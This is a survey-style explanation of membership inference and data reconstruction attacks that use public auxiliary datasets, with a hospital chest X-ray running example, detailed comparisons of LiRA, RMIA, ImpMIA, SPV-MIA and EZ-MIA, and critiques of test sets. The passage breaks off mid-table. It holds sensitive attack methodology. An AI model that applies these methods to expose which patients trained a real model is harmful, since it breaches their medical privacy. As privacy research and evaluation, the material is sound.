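# Public auxiliary datasets in reconstruction and membership inference attacks

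## What auxiliary data is and what attackers use it for

In research on machine-learning privacy, an auxiliary dataset is a set of records that an attacker holds and that resemble the private records the attacker wants to learn about. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier, the target model, on its patients' chest X-rays and lets outside clinics send in images and read the predictions. An attacker who can also use the service downloads an auxiliary dataset of a few hundred thousand chest X-rays that another hospital released for research. None of these images comes from the first hospital, but the attacker can use them to learn what chest X-rays look like and which diagnoses go with which images, and to practise the attack.

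In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the target model's training set. Records in the training set are called members, and all others are non-members. The attacker already has the record and learns only whether it is a member, but that can be sensitive. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that if a patient's record helped to train a model for a particular disease, the patient probably has that disease. Hospital models may also leak more than most because small patient cohorts often lead to models that memorise their training records (*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, 2026).

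The outsider may instead want the images themselves. Data reconstruction means recovering the content of private records from a model, or from signals that leave a participant during training or use. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), call membership inference a decision problem and reconstruction a search problem, since the attacker starts with no candidate record to test. Reconstruction from a trained model's outputs or parameters is called model inversion. Researchers disagree about how much it recovers of any individual. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, say it produces aggregate details of a class, which for the hospital would mean a typical pneumonia X-ray rather than any one patient's scan.

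Hospitals that cannot pool their records can still train a model together, but this lets an attacker observe more than the finished model. In federated learning, each participant keeps its data, computes how the shared model should change to fit that data, and sends the change (a gradient or model update) to a server. Gradient inversion is reconstruction from these updates. Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the participants' updates. In split learning, a participant runs the first layers of the network and sends the intermediate activations to another party, which runs the rest. An honest-but-curious attacker follows the agreed protocol and tries to learn from what it sees, while a malicious attacker departs from the protocol. Attackers may also collude by sharing data, access or attack results.

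### Four uses

The outsider cannot see which X-rays trained the hospital's classifier, so has no labelled examples of members and non-members to learn from. Shokri and colleagues solved this with shadow models, which other authors call reference models. These are imitations of the target that the attacker trains on auxiliary data, so the attacker knows which records went into each one. The attacker queries every shadow model with its own training records and an equal number of records it was not trained on, and labels the outputs "in" or "out". The attacker then trains another classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart, and applies it to the target's output on the record in question. The attack's median accuracy was 94% on a model that Google's cloud service had trained on 10,000 shopping records, and over 70% on a model trained on Texas hospital-discharge records, where guessing would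 give 50% in both cases.

Shokri and colleagues also built shadow data without real records, either from the statistics of each feature or by querying the target with random records and keeping those it classified with high confidence. The query method still gave 90% accuracy against the Google shopping model. But they warn that it may fail when the inputs are high-resolution images, because there are too many possible images to search. Someone attacking an X-ray model therefore looks for real X-rays.

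Reconstruction attacks also have to search this enormous space, and they use auxiliary data to train a generative model, a network that turns a short list of random numbers into a plausible record. Given a target model *f*, a generator *G* and a classification loss *L*, the attacker looks for the random numbers *z* that minimize *L*(*f*(*G*(*z*)), *y*). This gives a realistic image that the target confidently assigns to class *y*. Without a generator, a search over raw pixels can produce unrealistic images. Wen and colleagues show some that look like random noise, yet a classifier puts them in the intended class with confidence above 0.9.

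An attacker can also train a network to invert the target instead of searching for each image. The attacker feeds auxiliary X-rays through the target, records the outputs, and trains the network to reconstruct each X-ray from its output. Given the output for a private image, the network then produces a guess at that image. This method suits split learning, where the activations usually carry far more detail than a short list of class probabilities.

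Finally, attackers use auxiliary data for calibration. A model will classify easy X-rays confidently whether or not it trained on them, so high confidence alone is weak evidence of membership. Carlini and colleagues therefore train shadow models on auxiliary data that excludes the record in question, take the mean and variance of their confidence on it, and measure how unlikely the target model's confidence would be if the record were a non-member. This gives each record its own threshold, which their likelihood-ratio attack builds on.

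Shadow models are useful only to the extent that they behave like the target model. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports that shadow-model attacks are much less effective when the attacker lacks matched data and does not know how the target was trained.

### Similar data, same data and overlap

Wen and colleagues sort reconstruction attacks by the data available to the attacker: none, data from a similar distribution, or data from the same distribution. "Similar" might mean knowing that the private images are faces, and "same" might mean having other pictures of the same person. Of the ten attacks they examine, five need no data, four can work with similar data, and one needs data from the same distribution. Attacks without access to the model's internals tend to rely on data instead. The outsider with another hospital's X-rays has data from a similar distribution. Data from the same distribution would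 be other scans from the first hospital, or from somewhere indistinguishable from it.

The ladder leaves out overlap, the share of auxiliary records that are also in the victim's data. *Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024), a classification of privacy attacks, lists knowledge of the population and knowledge of the dataset as separate dimensions. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of colluding attackers, also treats overlap and similarity of distribution as different factors, and notes that in practice the attacker's data typically has no overlap. Either can be high while the other is low. If the first hospital had mixed the public X-rays into its own training set, every auxiliary record would be a member, even if those images bore little resemblance to the X-rays of the hospital's own patients. If one hospital's archive were instead split at random between victim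 and attacker, the two sets would have no overlap but nearly identical distributions.

In papers, "same distribution" usually means that the attacker's data and the target model's data are random splits of one dataset. Shokri and colleagues drew 10,000 shopping records at random for the target model and took the shadow models' data from the rest of the same file. The shadow data never overlapped with the target's, which they call the worst case for the attacker. That is true of overlap, but the similarity between the two sets is close to the best case because they came from the same source and were prepared the same way.

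Other papers split differently under the same label:

- *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) cuts one dataset into three random parts to represent an attacker who knows the general distribution but not the training set. The target and the shadow models both draw on one of the parts, so some records can appear in both.
- Carlini and colleagues train the target on half of a dataset and draw shadow training sets from the whole of it. They call the resulting overlap a strong assumption, and report that the attack works just as well without it.
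- Wen and colleagues keep the two parts of each dataset disjoint. For two of their three datasets, though, the target gets five classes of image and the attacker gets the other five, which is a much harder test.

Medical work makes the same assumption. *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging* (2021) considers an attacker who has samples from a brain-imaging model's training distribution but doesn't know which of them are members. Such samples are easy to get in an experiment, but a real outsider would have to find scans from the same sites or very similar ones.

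### What makes two sets of X-rays differ

Distribution match is how closely the auxiliary data resembles the victim's, and for medical images it has at least four parts.

The most obvious difference between datasets is the population they cover. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) compared X-rays from three American hospital systems. Patients were 63 years old on average at Mount Sinai in New York and 47 at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland.

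Label mix, the share of records with each diagnosis, can differ between public datasets. *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* reports that the label "no finding" covers 33.3% of the training images from MIMIC-CXR, a public set from a Boston hospital, and 8.85% of those from CheXpert, a public set from Stanford. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) studies the extreme case, in which the attacker has no examples of some class.

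The acquisition device also affects the image. Portable X-ray machines usually produce noisier images than stationary ones, as *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications* explains, and about 80% of the Mount Sinai images with a recorded machine type came from portable units. The effects of the device are hard to separate from those of the patient population, because patients too ill to stand often have the X-ray taken from front to back. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* notes that this view magnifies the heart.

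Preprocessing is everything done to an image between the X-ray machine and the saved file. *WindowNet* describes MIMIC-CXR as the only large public chest X-ray dataset that keeps the full 12-bit depth, or 4,096 shades of grey. An attacker can reduce the depth of these images to imitate a coarser dataset, but cannot restore depth that preprocessing has already removed.

An attacker often cannot check how well a public dataset matches the target's training data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reports that most public datasets do not document acquisition settings or preprocessing. According to *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026), PadChest, a large Spanish dataset, gives only the scanner's manufacturer. The radiology resident consulted for that paper named the scanner as the main source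 of variety in X-rays.

Datasets can remain distinguishable even after their obvious differences are removed. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) converted four public chest X-ray datasets to one file format and size, cropped each image to the lungs and blacked out the top corners, where machine markings tend to sit. A network still identified an image's source dataset about 99% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given only the outlines of the organs, it was right almost 89% of the time.

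Attacks across hospitals may still work even if a network can tell which hospital an X-ray came from. The network can use any difference between the images, but an attack is weakened only by differences that change how the target behaves. Diagnostic models are better evidence of those differences, and their results suggest that another hospital's X-rays can be a fair or poor substitute. Rafferty and Rajan trained a diagnostic model on PadChest that scored 0.944 on new PadChest images, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.814 on the NIH images and 0.646 on CheXpert.

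### Measuring success

AUC, the scale just mentioned, is the chance that a membership inference attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member. Carlini and colleagues argue that AUC hides what matters. They prefer the true-positive rate (TPR) at a low false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of members the attack identifies when it may wrongly flag only a small, fixed share of non-members.

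Suppose the hospital's model was trained on X-rays from 1,000 patients but not on those from another 1,000. An attack gives its highest scores to 50 of the members and ranks everyone else at random. Its AUC is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, barely better than guessing. Yet if the attacker accepts one false flag per 1,000 non-members (an FPR of 0.1%), the attack identifies those 50 people and perhaps one more, for a TPR of about 5%. Conversely, Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack that flags any record the model fits well. It was right 60% of the time overall but identified no members at an FPR of 0.1%.

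Even a 0.1% false positive rate can be too high if members are rare. If the same attacker tests 100,000 people, of whom 100 are members, the attack flags about 100 nonmembers and 5 members.

Reconstruction needs other measures. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between the pixels of a reconstructed image and its original. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale where higher is better. For pixel values between 0 and 1, an MSE of 0.1 is 10 decibels and 0.01 is 20. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and reaches 1 for identical images. All three compare a single pair of images, so an attack that produces the same good likeness a thousand times can score well. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two whole sets of images through the averages and spread of features that a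 standard network extracts, and lower means more alike. FID can also mislead, as in Wen and colleagues' tests, where an attack whose output clearly showed faces had a worse FID (about 358) than one whose output often did not (about 235).

Auxiliary data complicates all of these scores, because a generator trained on public X-rays will produce convincing X-rays whether or not the target leaks anything. The prior is what the attacker believes about a record before seeing the model or its signals. Cummings and colleagues therefore include a baseline in the description of any attack, often the same attacker with the same auxiliary data but no access to the model. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change what the hospital releases. In its simplest form, adding or removing one patient's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, about 2.7 when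 ε is 1. The guarantee does not limit what an attacker can guess from public X-rays alone.

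## Membership inference when the attacker's images come from another source

When an attacker trains shadow models on another hospital's X-rays, the training images differ from the target model's in scanners, patient population and mix of diagnoses, as well as in the individual patients. The attacker can mistake the effects of these other differences for signs of membership. Researchers have mostly used small photographs to measure how much this weakens the attack, because photographs are plentiful and easy to recombine. They usually test on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 tiny images of animals and vehicles in ten classes.

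### How LiRA and RMIA score a record

Many of these experiments use LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2021. It tests a record *x* in four steps:

1. The attacker draws many training sets from the auxiliary data, adds *x* to half of them, and trains a shadow model on each set.
2. The attacker queries every shadow model with *x* and notes *p*, the probability that the model gives to the correct class. These probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, so the attacker converts each one to a score, φ(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The scores roughly follow a bell curve.
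3. The attacker fits one Gaussian (a bell curve) to the scores from shadow models that trained on *x*, with mean μ_in and variance σ²_in. A second Gaussian, with mean μ_out and variance σ²_out, describes the scores from shadow models that did not.
4. The attacker queries the target with *x*, converts the answer to a score *s*, and computes the ratio

Λ(*x*) = N(*s*; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(*s*; μ_out, σ²_out)

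where N(*s*; μ, σ²) is the height of the bell curve at *s*. A ratio above 1 favours membership, and the attacker flags *x* if the ratio passes a chosen threshold.

Suppose the target gives the correct diagnosis for an X-ray a probability of 97%, which is a score of about 3.5. If the X-ray is unusual, shadow models trained on it might average 4 and the others 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is then about 19, which is good evidence of membership. For a typical X-ray, the two averages might be 4 and 3.5, and the same 97% gives a ratio of 0.87, which is no evidence of membership. If both bell curves are right, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other test of the score *s* finds more members at the same false-positive rate.

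LiRA identified 8.4% of the members of a CIFAR-10 classifier's training set at a false positive rate of 0.1%, using 256 shadow models trained on data from the target's own dataset. The original shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues identified 0.3% in the same comparison.

The full attack takes a lot of compute because the attacker has to train new shadow models for each new batch of records. An offline version avoids this by using only shadow models trained without *x*, as in the calibration described earlier. Carlini and colleagues found that this lowered the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% by at most a fifth. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the same code and got much weaker results from the offline version.

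Much of the error caused by auxiliary data from another source comes from a poor estimate of μ_out, which is how confident the hospital's model would be on an X-ray if it had never trained on it. Shadow models trained on images from elsewhere are usually less confident on that X-ray, so the estimate is usually too low. A non-member from the hospital's own scanner can then look like a member, because the hospital's model has trained on thousands of similar images and the shadow models have not.

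The attack that Zarifzadeh and colleagues proposed, RMIA (short for "robust membership inference attack"), adds a comparison with other records. The attacker divides the target's confidence in *x* by the average confidence of the shadow models in *x*, does the same for many records *z* that the target did not train on, and compares the two:

LR(*x*, *z*) = [Pr(*x*|θ) / Pr(*x*)] / [Pr(*z*|θ) / Pr(*z*)]

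Here θ is the target model, Pr(*x*|θ) is its confidence in *x*, and Pr(*x*) is the shadow models' average confidence in *x*. The membership score is the share of records *z* for which the ratio is at least γ. Zarifzadeh and colleagues set γ to 2.

If the shadow models are less confident than the target on all records, the numerator and denominator of the ratio both rise and much of the error cancels. This only works if the *z* records resemble the target's data. In the paper's default setup, they are the target's own non-members, and an outsider with public X-rays could not count on so close a match.

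RMIA works with far fewer models. With one shadow model on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.686, against 0.532 for offline LiRA. With 254 models, the full version of RMIA scored 0.723 and the full version of LiRA scored 0.720. RMIA also does not need many comparison records. In a separate run, its AUC was 0.683 with 2,500 records and 0.692 with 25,000.

### The CINIC-10 experiments

CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 with 210,000 images of the same ten kinds of object from ImageNet, a much larger collection. It therefore offers two sources with the same labels but different images.

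Carlini and colleagues used it to test the effect of overlapping training data separately from the effect of matching distributions. They trained a target and 128 shadow models on 50,000 images each, and used the offline attack. The attack did equally well whether or not the shadow data included any of the target's training images. Then they trained the target on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models on the ImageNet images alone. TPR fell, but AUC was much higher. They plotted these results without giving numbers, called the rise in AUC surprising, and left it for others to explain.

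One possible explanation is the choice of non-members in the test. The paper does not specify which non-members it used with the shifted data. If they included ImageNet images, the shadow models would have been more confident about those images than the target model was, and the attack would have given them very low scores. AUC would then rise because the attack was separating CIFAR-10 images from ImageNet images. The same fault affects tests on language models.

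The fall in TPR is easier to explain. At an FPR of 0.1%, the threshold depends only on the few highest-scoring non-members. If bad calibration pushes 0.2% of non-members above every member, TPR at that FPR drops to zero, while AUC falls by no more than 0.002.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues later ran a similar test and did give numbers. Their targets trained on CIFAR-10, and their shadow models trained on either CIFAR-10 or CINIC-10. Besides RMIA and offline LiRA they tried Attack-R, a 2022 method that scores a record by the share of shadow models that fit it worse than the target does. With four shadow models, the results were:

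| Attack | TPR at 0.01% FPR, CIFAR-10 shadow data | TPR at 0.01% FPR, CINIC-10 shadow data | AUC, CIFAR-10 shadow data | AUC, CINIC-10 shadow data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMIA | 2.91% | 0.22% | 0.710 | 0.668 |
| Offline LiRA | 0.97% | 0.03% | 0.546 | 0.552 |
| Attack-R | 0.65% | 0.04% | 0.635 | 0.615 |

Every attack lost more than 90% of its TPR but no more than about four points of AUC. Looking only at AUC would therefore make the source of the shadow data seem almost irrelevant. LiRA's AUC rose slightly, as it had in 2021, but the rise is not dependable, because with two shadow models instead of four the AUC fell from 0.544 to 0.526.

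Using images from another source may weaken the attack more than these results show. CINIC-10 contains the CIFAR-10 images, and Zarifzadeh and colleagues do not say that they removed them. If they left them in, some of the shadow data came from the same source as the target model's data.

### Why unrelated photographs once seemed good enough

He, Li and colleagues (2022) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR*, that an attacker does not need data from the same distribution. Their target was a classifier for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of everyday objects and animals. The attack was right 96.0% of the time with shadow data from CIFAR-100, and 95.8% of the time with shadow data from Place80, a set of photographs of 80 kinds of scene.

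The two findings are compatible, because He and colleagues measured accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members. If both kinds of error are equally common, 96% accuracy means the attack wrongly flags 4% of non-members, which is 400 times the false-positive rate in the table above. An attack can therefore lose little accuracy but detect far fewer members at low false-positive rates.

The target models were also badly overfitted. Each was trained on only 10,000 images, without the random cropping and flipping that normally reduce memorisation. On average, the CIFAR-100 models classified 100% of their training images correctly but only 32.5% of new ones. Without shadow data, an attacker could therefore call every correctly classified image a member and every other image a non-member, and be right about 84% of the time (the average of 100% for members and 67.5% for non-members).

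The attack in the shadow-data comparison uses only the target's three highest class probabilities. When a model is this much more confident about its training images, the attacker can learn from almost any overfitted shadow model that very high confidence means membership. It makes little difference whether the shadow model was trained on images of animals or airports. The confidence gap is much smaller when a model generalises well, so the attacker has to compare the target's output on each record with that of a similar model trained without it, which requires matched data.

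He and colleagues also tested a more realistic attack, collecting about 550 images per class from Naver, a South Korean search engine, by searching for the CIFAR-100 class names. Against one type of network, shadow models trained on these images gave an accuracy of 98.3%, compared with 98.2% for real CIFAR-100 data. This shows how easily someone can assemble a set of everyday photographs with the right labels. But the test used the same overfitted targets and metric, so it provides little evidence about an attacker who needs to be confident about individuals.

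### Removing the attacker's assumptions one at a time

An attacker whose images come from another source usually also has the wrong training recipe. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA still works despite some of these mismatches. The choice of optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) hardly mattered, and using shadow models of a different size from the target network cut TPR from about 5% to 4%. A wrong guess about data augmentation, the random changes to images during training, weakened the attack most.

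The experiments in *ImpMIA* compare the two problems directly. In the baseline the attacker knows how the target was trained, holds a pool of images from the same distribution, and knows that half of the pool are members. The experiments then remove each assumption separately, and finally all three together. These are the results on CINIC-10, as TPR at an FPR of 0.01%:

| Attack | All assumptions hold | Unknown training settings | Shifted data | Unknown share of members | None hold |
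|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 7.59% | 5.81% | 3.73% | 5.70% | 2.27% |
| Attack-R | 4.62% | 1.62% | 3.27% | 2.42% | 0.31% |
| RMIA | 0.24% | 0.92% | 0.28% | 0.34% | 0.15% |

LiRA lost 51% of its TPR when the data was shifted and 23% when the training settings were unknown. Attack-R lost 29% and 65%, respectively. RMIA's TPR was so low even with every assumption met that its results show little about the effect of either change. Zarifzadeh and colleagues had measured a TPR of 6.77% for the full version of RMIA on the same dataset and at the same FPR. *ImpMIA* attributes the gap to a difference in how the target model was trained, and describes RMIA as very sensitive to such details.

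Neither unknown settings nor shifted data is always the worse problem, and the ranking also depends on how far the attacker's settings or data are from the target's. In the "unknown settings" condition, the shadow models used twice the batch size, a tenth of the learning rate, ten times the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 100 passes over the data instead of 400. The "shifted data" condition was mild because 30,000 of the 50,000 images in the pool still came from the right distribution, whereas an outsider with another hospital's X-rays would have no images from it.

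The shift also changed the non-members in the test. The target trained on 25,000 of the matched images, which left 5,000 matched non-members and 20,000 foreign ones. The drop in TPR therefore combines the effects of worse shadow models and different non-members. With 25,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.01% allows only two false positives, so a couple of odd images can change the result substantially, although the figures are averages over five targets.

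*ImpMIA* also proposes an attack that uses no shadow models. It relies on a theoretical result that a trained network's weights are approximately a weighted sum of contributions from its training records. The attacker takes a pool of candidate records, computes what each would contribute, and solves for the coefficients that best reproduce the weights. Records with large coefficients are probably members. On CINIC-10, this attack reached 5.32% when none of the three assumptions held, more than twice LiRA's figure, but LiRA did twice as well when all three held.

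The attacker needs the model's weights and a pool of images that contains much of the training set. When the pool held only 10% of the target's training images, the attack performed about as well as LiRA on CIFAR-10, with a true positive rate of 3.01% against 2.98% at an FPR of 0.1%. The attack suits someone who wants to know whether a company trained on their own dataset, but it does not help an outsider who has images from a different hospital and can only query the model.

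### Thresholds set on the wrong data

All of the TPR figures so far rely on information that a real attacker lacks. The researchers knew who the members were, so they could pick the threshold that gave an FPR of exactly 0.01%. A real attacker has to choose the threshold using auxiliary data, and it may not give the same FPR on the target.

Suppose an attacker sets a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of non-members in the auxiliary data. If the scores follow a bell curve, the threshold sits 2.33 standard deviations above the average non-member. Suppose also that the hospital's real non-members score half a standard deviation higher, perhaps because the target model was trained on images from their scanner and the shadow models were not. The threshold is then only 1.83 standard deviations above their average, so it wrongly flags about 3.4% of them.

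The attacker tests 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 (1%) are members, and finds 100 of the members, a TPR of 10%. At the intended FPR there would be 990 false alarms, so about 9% of the people flagged would be members. At the real FPR there are about 3,360 false alarms, and the share falls to 3%. The attacker sees only a longer list of names. (In practice the members' scores would probably shift too, which would change the TPR. The example holds it fixed to isolate the effect of the false alarms.)

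The same shift of half a standard deviation raises the FPR by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. It multiplies an intended FPR of 1% by 3.4, one of 0.1% by 4.8, and one of 0.001% by about 8. An attacker who wants to be nearly certain about a few individuals therefore depends most on having the right auxiliary data.

Jebreel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, measured how well thresholds carry over from other models to the target. They chose LiRA because, in comparisons they cite, it finds more members than RMIA when the attacker can train more than 128 shadow models. They trained 256 models per experiment and used each in turn as the target. The attacker's threshold was the median of the thresholds that would have worked on the other models.

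They also trained their targets more carefully than most earlier work. With more varied augmentation and other standard measures against overfitting, their CIFAR-10 models were slightly more accurate on new images (94.1% against 93.6%) and much harder to attack. Even with an ideal threshold, LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. It fell to 0.5% when they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, as is common in medicine, where data is scarce.

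For the carefully trained CIFAR-10 models, thresholds meant to give a false positive rate of 0.001% gave 0.033% on average, 33 times the target. Precision, the share of flagged records that were members, averaged 91% when 10% of the candidates were members and 67% when 1% were. With the pretrained network, precision averaged only 71% even when 10% of the candidates were members. For the overfitted models used in earlier papers, precision barely changed, because members stood out so clearly that an approximate threshold was enough.

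The actual FPR varied widely between targets. Its mean was 0.033% and its standard deviation was 0.466%, which is only possible if at least one target had an FPR above 6%. Most targets must have been close to the intended rate, while a few were far from it. An attacker who faces a single hospital's model has no way to know which group it belongs to.

The thresholds failed to carry over between models even though the shadow data came from the target's own dataset. An attacker without data from that dataset needs a threshold that also works across data sources. Jebreel and colleagues did not test this, but they cite earlier work in which thresholds from shadow models transferred poorly across datasets and architectures.

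### Shadow sets drawn from one pool

The matched-data results used as the baseline for these comparisons may be too high. Because data is limited, researchers usually draw every model's training set from the same dataset, often using half of it each time. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, showed that this makes models look more alike than they should, because any two training sets share many records.

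If each training set has *N* records and the pool has *N*₊, the variance that comes from the choice of data shrinks by a factor of about

*f* = 1 − *N* / *N*₊

which is 0.5 when each set uses half the pool. LiRA judges the distance between μ_in and μ_out relative to the spread of the scores, so a spread that is too small makes members and non-members look easier to separate. For bell curves, the AUC for a single record is

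AUC = Φ( (μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out) )

where Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *t*. Shrinking both variances by *f* divides the denominator by √2 when *f* is 0.5. A true AUC of 0.60 would then come out as 0.64, and a true 0.75 as 0.83.

Jälkö and colleagues confirmed the effect on census records and on PatchCamelyon, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue. They fixed the size of the training sets and varied the size of the pool. The larger the fraction of the pool that each set used, the more the average AUC exceeded the estimate from a much larger population. Dividing the measured variances by *f* removed most of the excess on the tissue images. On the census records it overcorrected when the fraction was large, because some of the variance came from randomness in training, which does not depend on the pool. A better correction estimates this part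 of the variance separately from the part that depends on the pool, but it requires training more models.

This bias affects LiRA's main results, the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zarifzadeh and colleagues, and those of Jebreel and colleagues, because each model was trained on about half of one dataset. Carlini and colleagues' comparison of overlapping and disjoint data is less affected because each model was trained on 50,000 of at least 220,000 images, so *f* was about 0.8.

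If a real attacker had a limited public dataset, the shadow models' scores would vary too little, while the target's scores would keep their full spread because the hospital did not draw its patients from the attacker's pool. If each shadow set used half of the public data and all of the variance came from the choice of data, a threshold meant to flag 1% of non-members would sit at 1.64 true standard deviations instead of 2.33, and would flag 5% of them. This would happen even if the public X-rays matched the hospital's perfectly.

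## Membership inference on language models: reference text and misleading tests

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a public pre-trained language model, or trains it further, on its discharge letters. An attacker has one patient's letter and wants to know whether it was in the training set.

### Subtracting the loss of a reference model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a text is the average of −log *p* over the tokens, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Training on a text lowers the loss on that text, so the simplest attack flags any text with a low loss. But a text made up of stock phrases has a low loss even if the model wasn't trained on it.

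The usual remedy is to train a reference model, or shadow model, on similar text and subtract:

score(*x*) = *L*_ref(*x*) − *L*_target(*x*)

A high score means that the target finds *x* much less surprising than the reference model does. This is a simpler relative of LiRA, with one reference model and no bell curves. It only works if the reference text is a good match, as two sentences with invented losses show:

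| Sentence | Member? | Target's loss | Loss of reference trained on similar letters | Score | Loss of reference trained on news | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Discharged home in stable condition." | No | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| "Rash appeared after her second harp lesson." | Yes | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 1.4 |

An attacker who used only the target's loss would pick the stock phrase. The matched reference corrects this, because it also assigns the stock phrase a low loss. With the news reference, the attacker would pick the stock phrase again, because the score mostly measures how much a sentence sounds like a discharge letter. A non-member from the hospital's own scanner can look like a member for the same reason.

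*Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The attack's AUC was highest with reference text from the target's own dataset, lower with text from the same domain, and lowest with unrelated text.

### Letting the target write the reference text

Discharge letters are private, so the attacker may have nothing similar. Fu and colleagues proposed getting the text from the target itself. Their attack, SPV-MIA, has four steps:

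1. The attacker takes short snippets of public text, ideally of the same kind, and asks the target to continue them.
2. The attacker fine-tunes a fresh copy of the public base model on the continuations. This copy is the reference model.
3. The attacker makes slightly reworded versions of the candidate text by masking a fifth of its tokens and having another model fill the gaps. If the target memorised the candidate, it should give the original a noticeably higher probability than the rewordings.
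4. The attacker measures the same difference on the reference model and compares the two.

The continuations imitate the hospital's style, so the reference model learns which phrases are common there. The continuations should reveal little about any single letter, unless the target reproduces its training data. The attacker needs token probabilities from the target and a way to fine-tune the base model.

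Across four models and three datasets of news and Wikipedia text, SPV-MIA had an average AUC of 0.924 and a TPR of 46.9% at an FPR of 1%. An attack that used a real auxiliary dataset for its reference model averaged 0.749 and 13.9%. The self-written text accounts for most of SPV-MIA's success. On two of the models, the average AUC was 0.92 for the full attack, 0.89 without the rewordings and 0.65 without the reference model. The choice of snippets made little difference, since unrelated ones lowered performance by at most 3.6%. Using 1,000 queries worked about as well as using 10,000.

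*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports weaker results from running the published code on models trained for three passes over the data instead of ten. AUC ranged from 0.756 to 0.927, and TPR at an FPR of 1% ranged from 4.9% to 31.4%. For the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the TPR was 4.9%, compared with the 55.4% that Fu and colleagues had reported. Fewer passes probably explain part of the gap, since repetition increases memorisation, but other training details also differed.

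The attacker may not need any reference text, because the public base model can serve as the reference. In the same tests, subtracting the target's loss from the base model's gave an average AUC of 0.78, against 0.84 for SPV-MIA. The subtraction method had the higher AUC on all three models fine-tuned on XSum, a set of news articles.

Ilić and colleagues improved on this with EZ-MIA, which uses only the tokens where the target's top prediction is wrong. For each one, the attacker computes how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the log-probability of the correct token, then divides the total increase by the total decrease. Training on a letter raises the probability of the correct tokens even where the model still predicts the wrong ones. Stock phrases probably count for less, because a fine-tuned model usually predicts them correctly. On the nine model and dataset combinations on which they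 tested SPV-MIA, EZ-MIA's TPR at an FPR of 1% ranged from 9.4% to 82.6%.

They also varied the reference model in a smaller experiment on XSum:

| Reference model for EZ-MIA | AUC |
|---|---|
| Public base model | 0.895 |
| Base model fine-tuned on the target's own output | 0.891 |
| Base model fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text | 0.864 |
| A different, smaller public model | 0.789 |

For this attack, the right base model matters more than the right text, and the way the owner fine-tunes matters even more. When GPT-2 was the base model and XSum the private data, EZ-MIA found 82.6% of members after full fine-tuning but only 1.5% after LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains a small set of added weights. LoRA protected larger models less. On Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters, EZ-MIA found 99.0% of members after full fine-tuning and 17.6% after LoRA. On PubMed abstracts, the closest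 of the tested datasets to medical records, the true positive rate (TPR) ranged from 4.6% to 46.4% across four models.

### Tests that a classifier can pass without the model

The fine-tuning experiments drew members and non-members from the same dataset. Researchers who study large pre-trained models often cannot do this, because the developer did not hold out a random part of the data. Many instead take members from sources the developer probably used, and non-members from material published after the model's cut-off date.

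WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested a rule that labels a page a member if it mentions no date from 2023 or later. At a false positive rate of 5%, the rule found 52.3% of members without using a language model, while the best published attack, which did use one, found 43.2%. A classifier based only on which words appear on the page found 94.7%.

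Das and colleagues call such methods blind baselines. Theirs beat the best reported attack on all eight test sets they examined, including these five:

| Test set | Measure | Best attack on the model | Blind baseline | Difference between members and non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% | Years between the events |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 | Publication dates |
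| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% | Years of the works cited |
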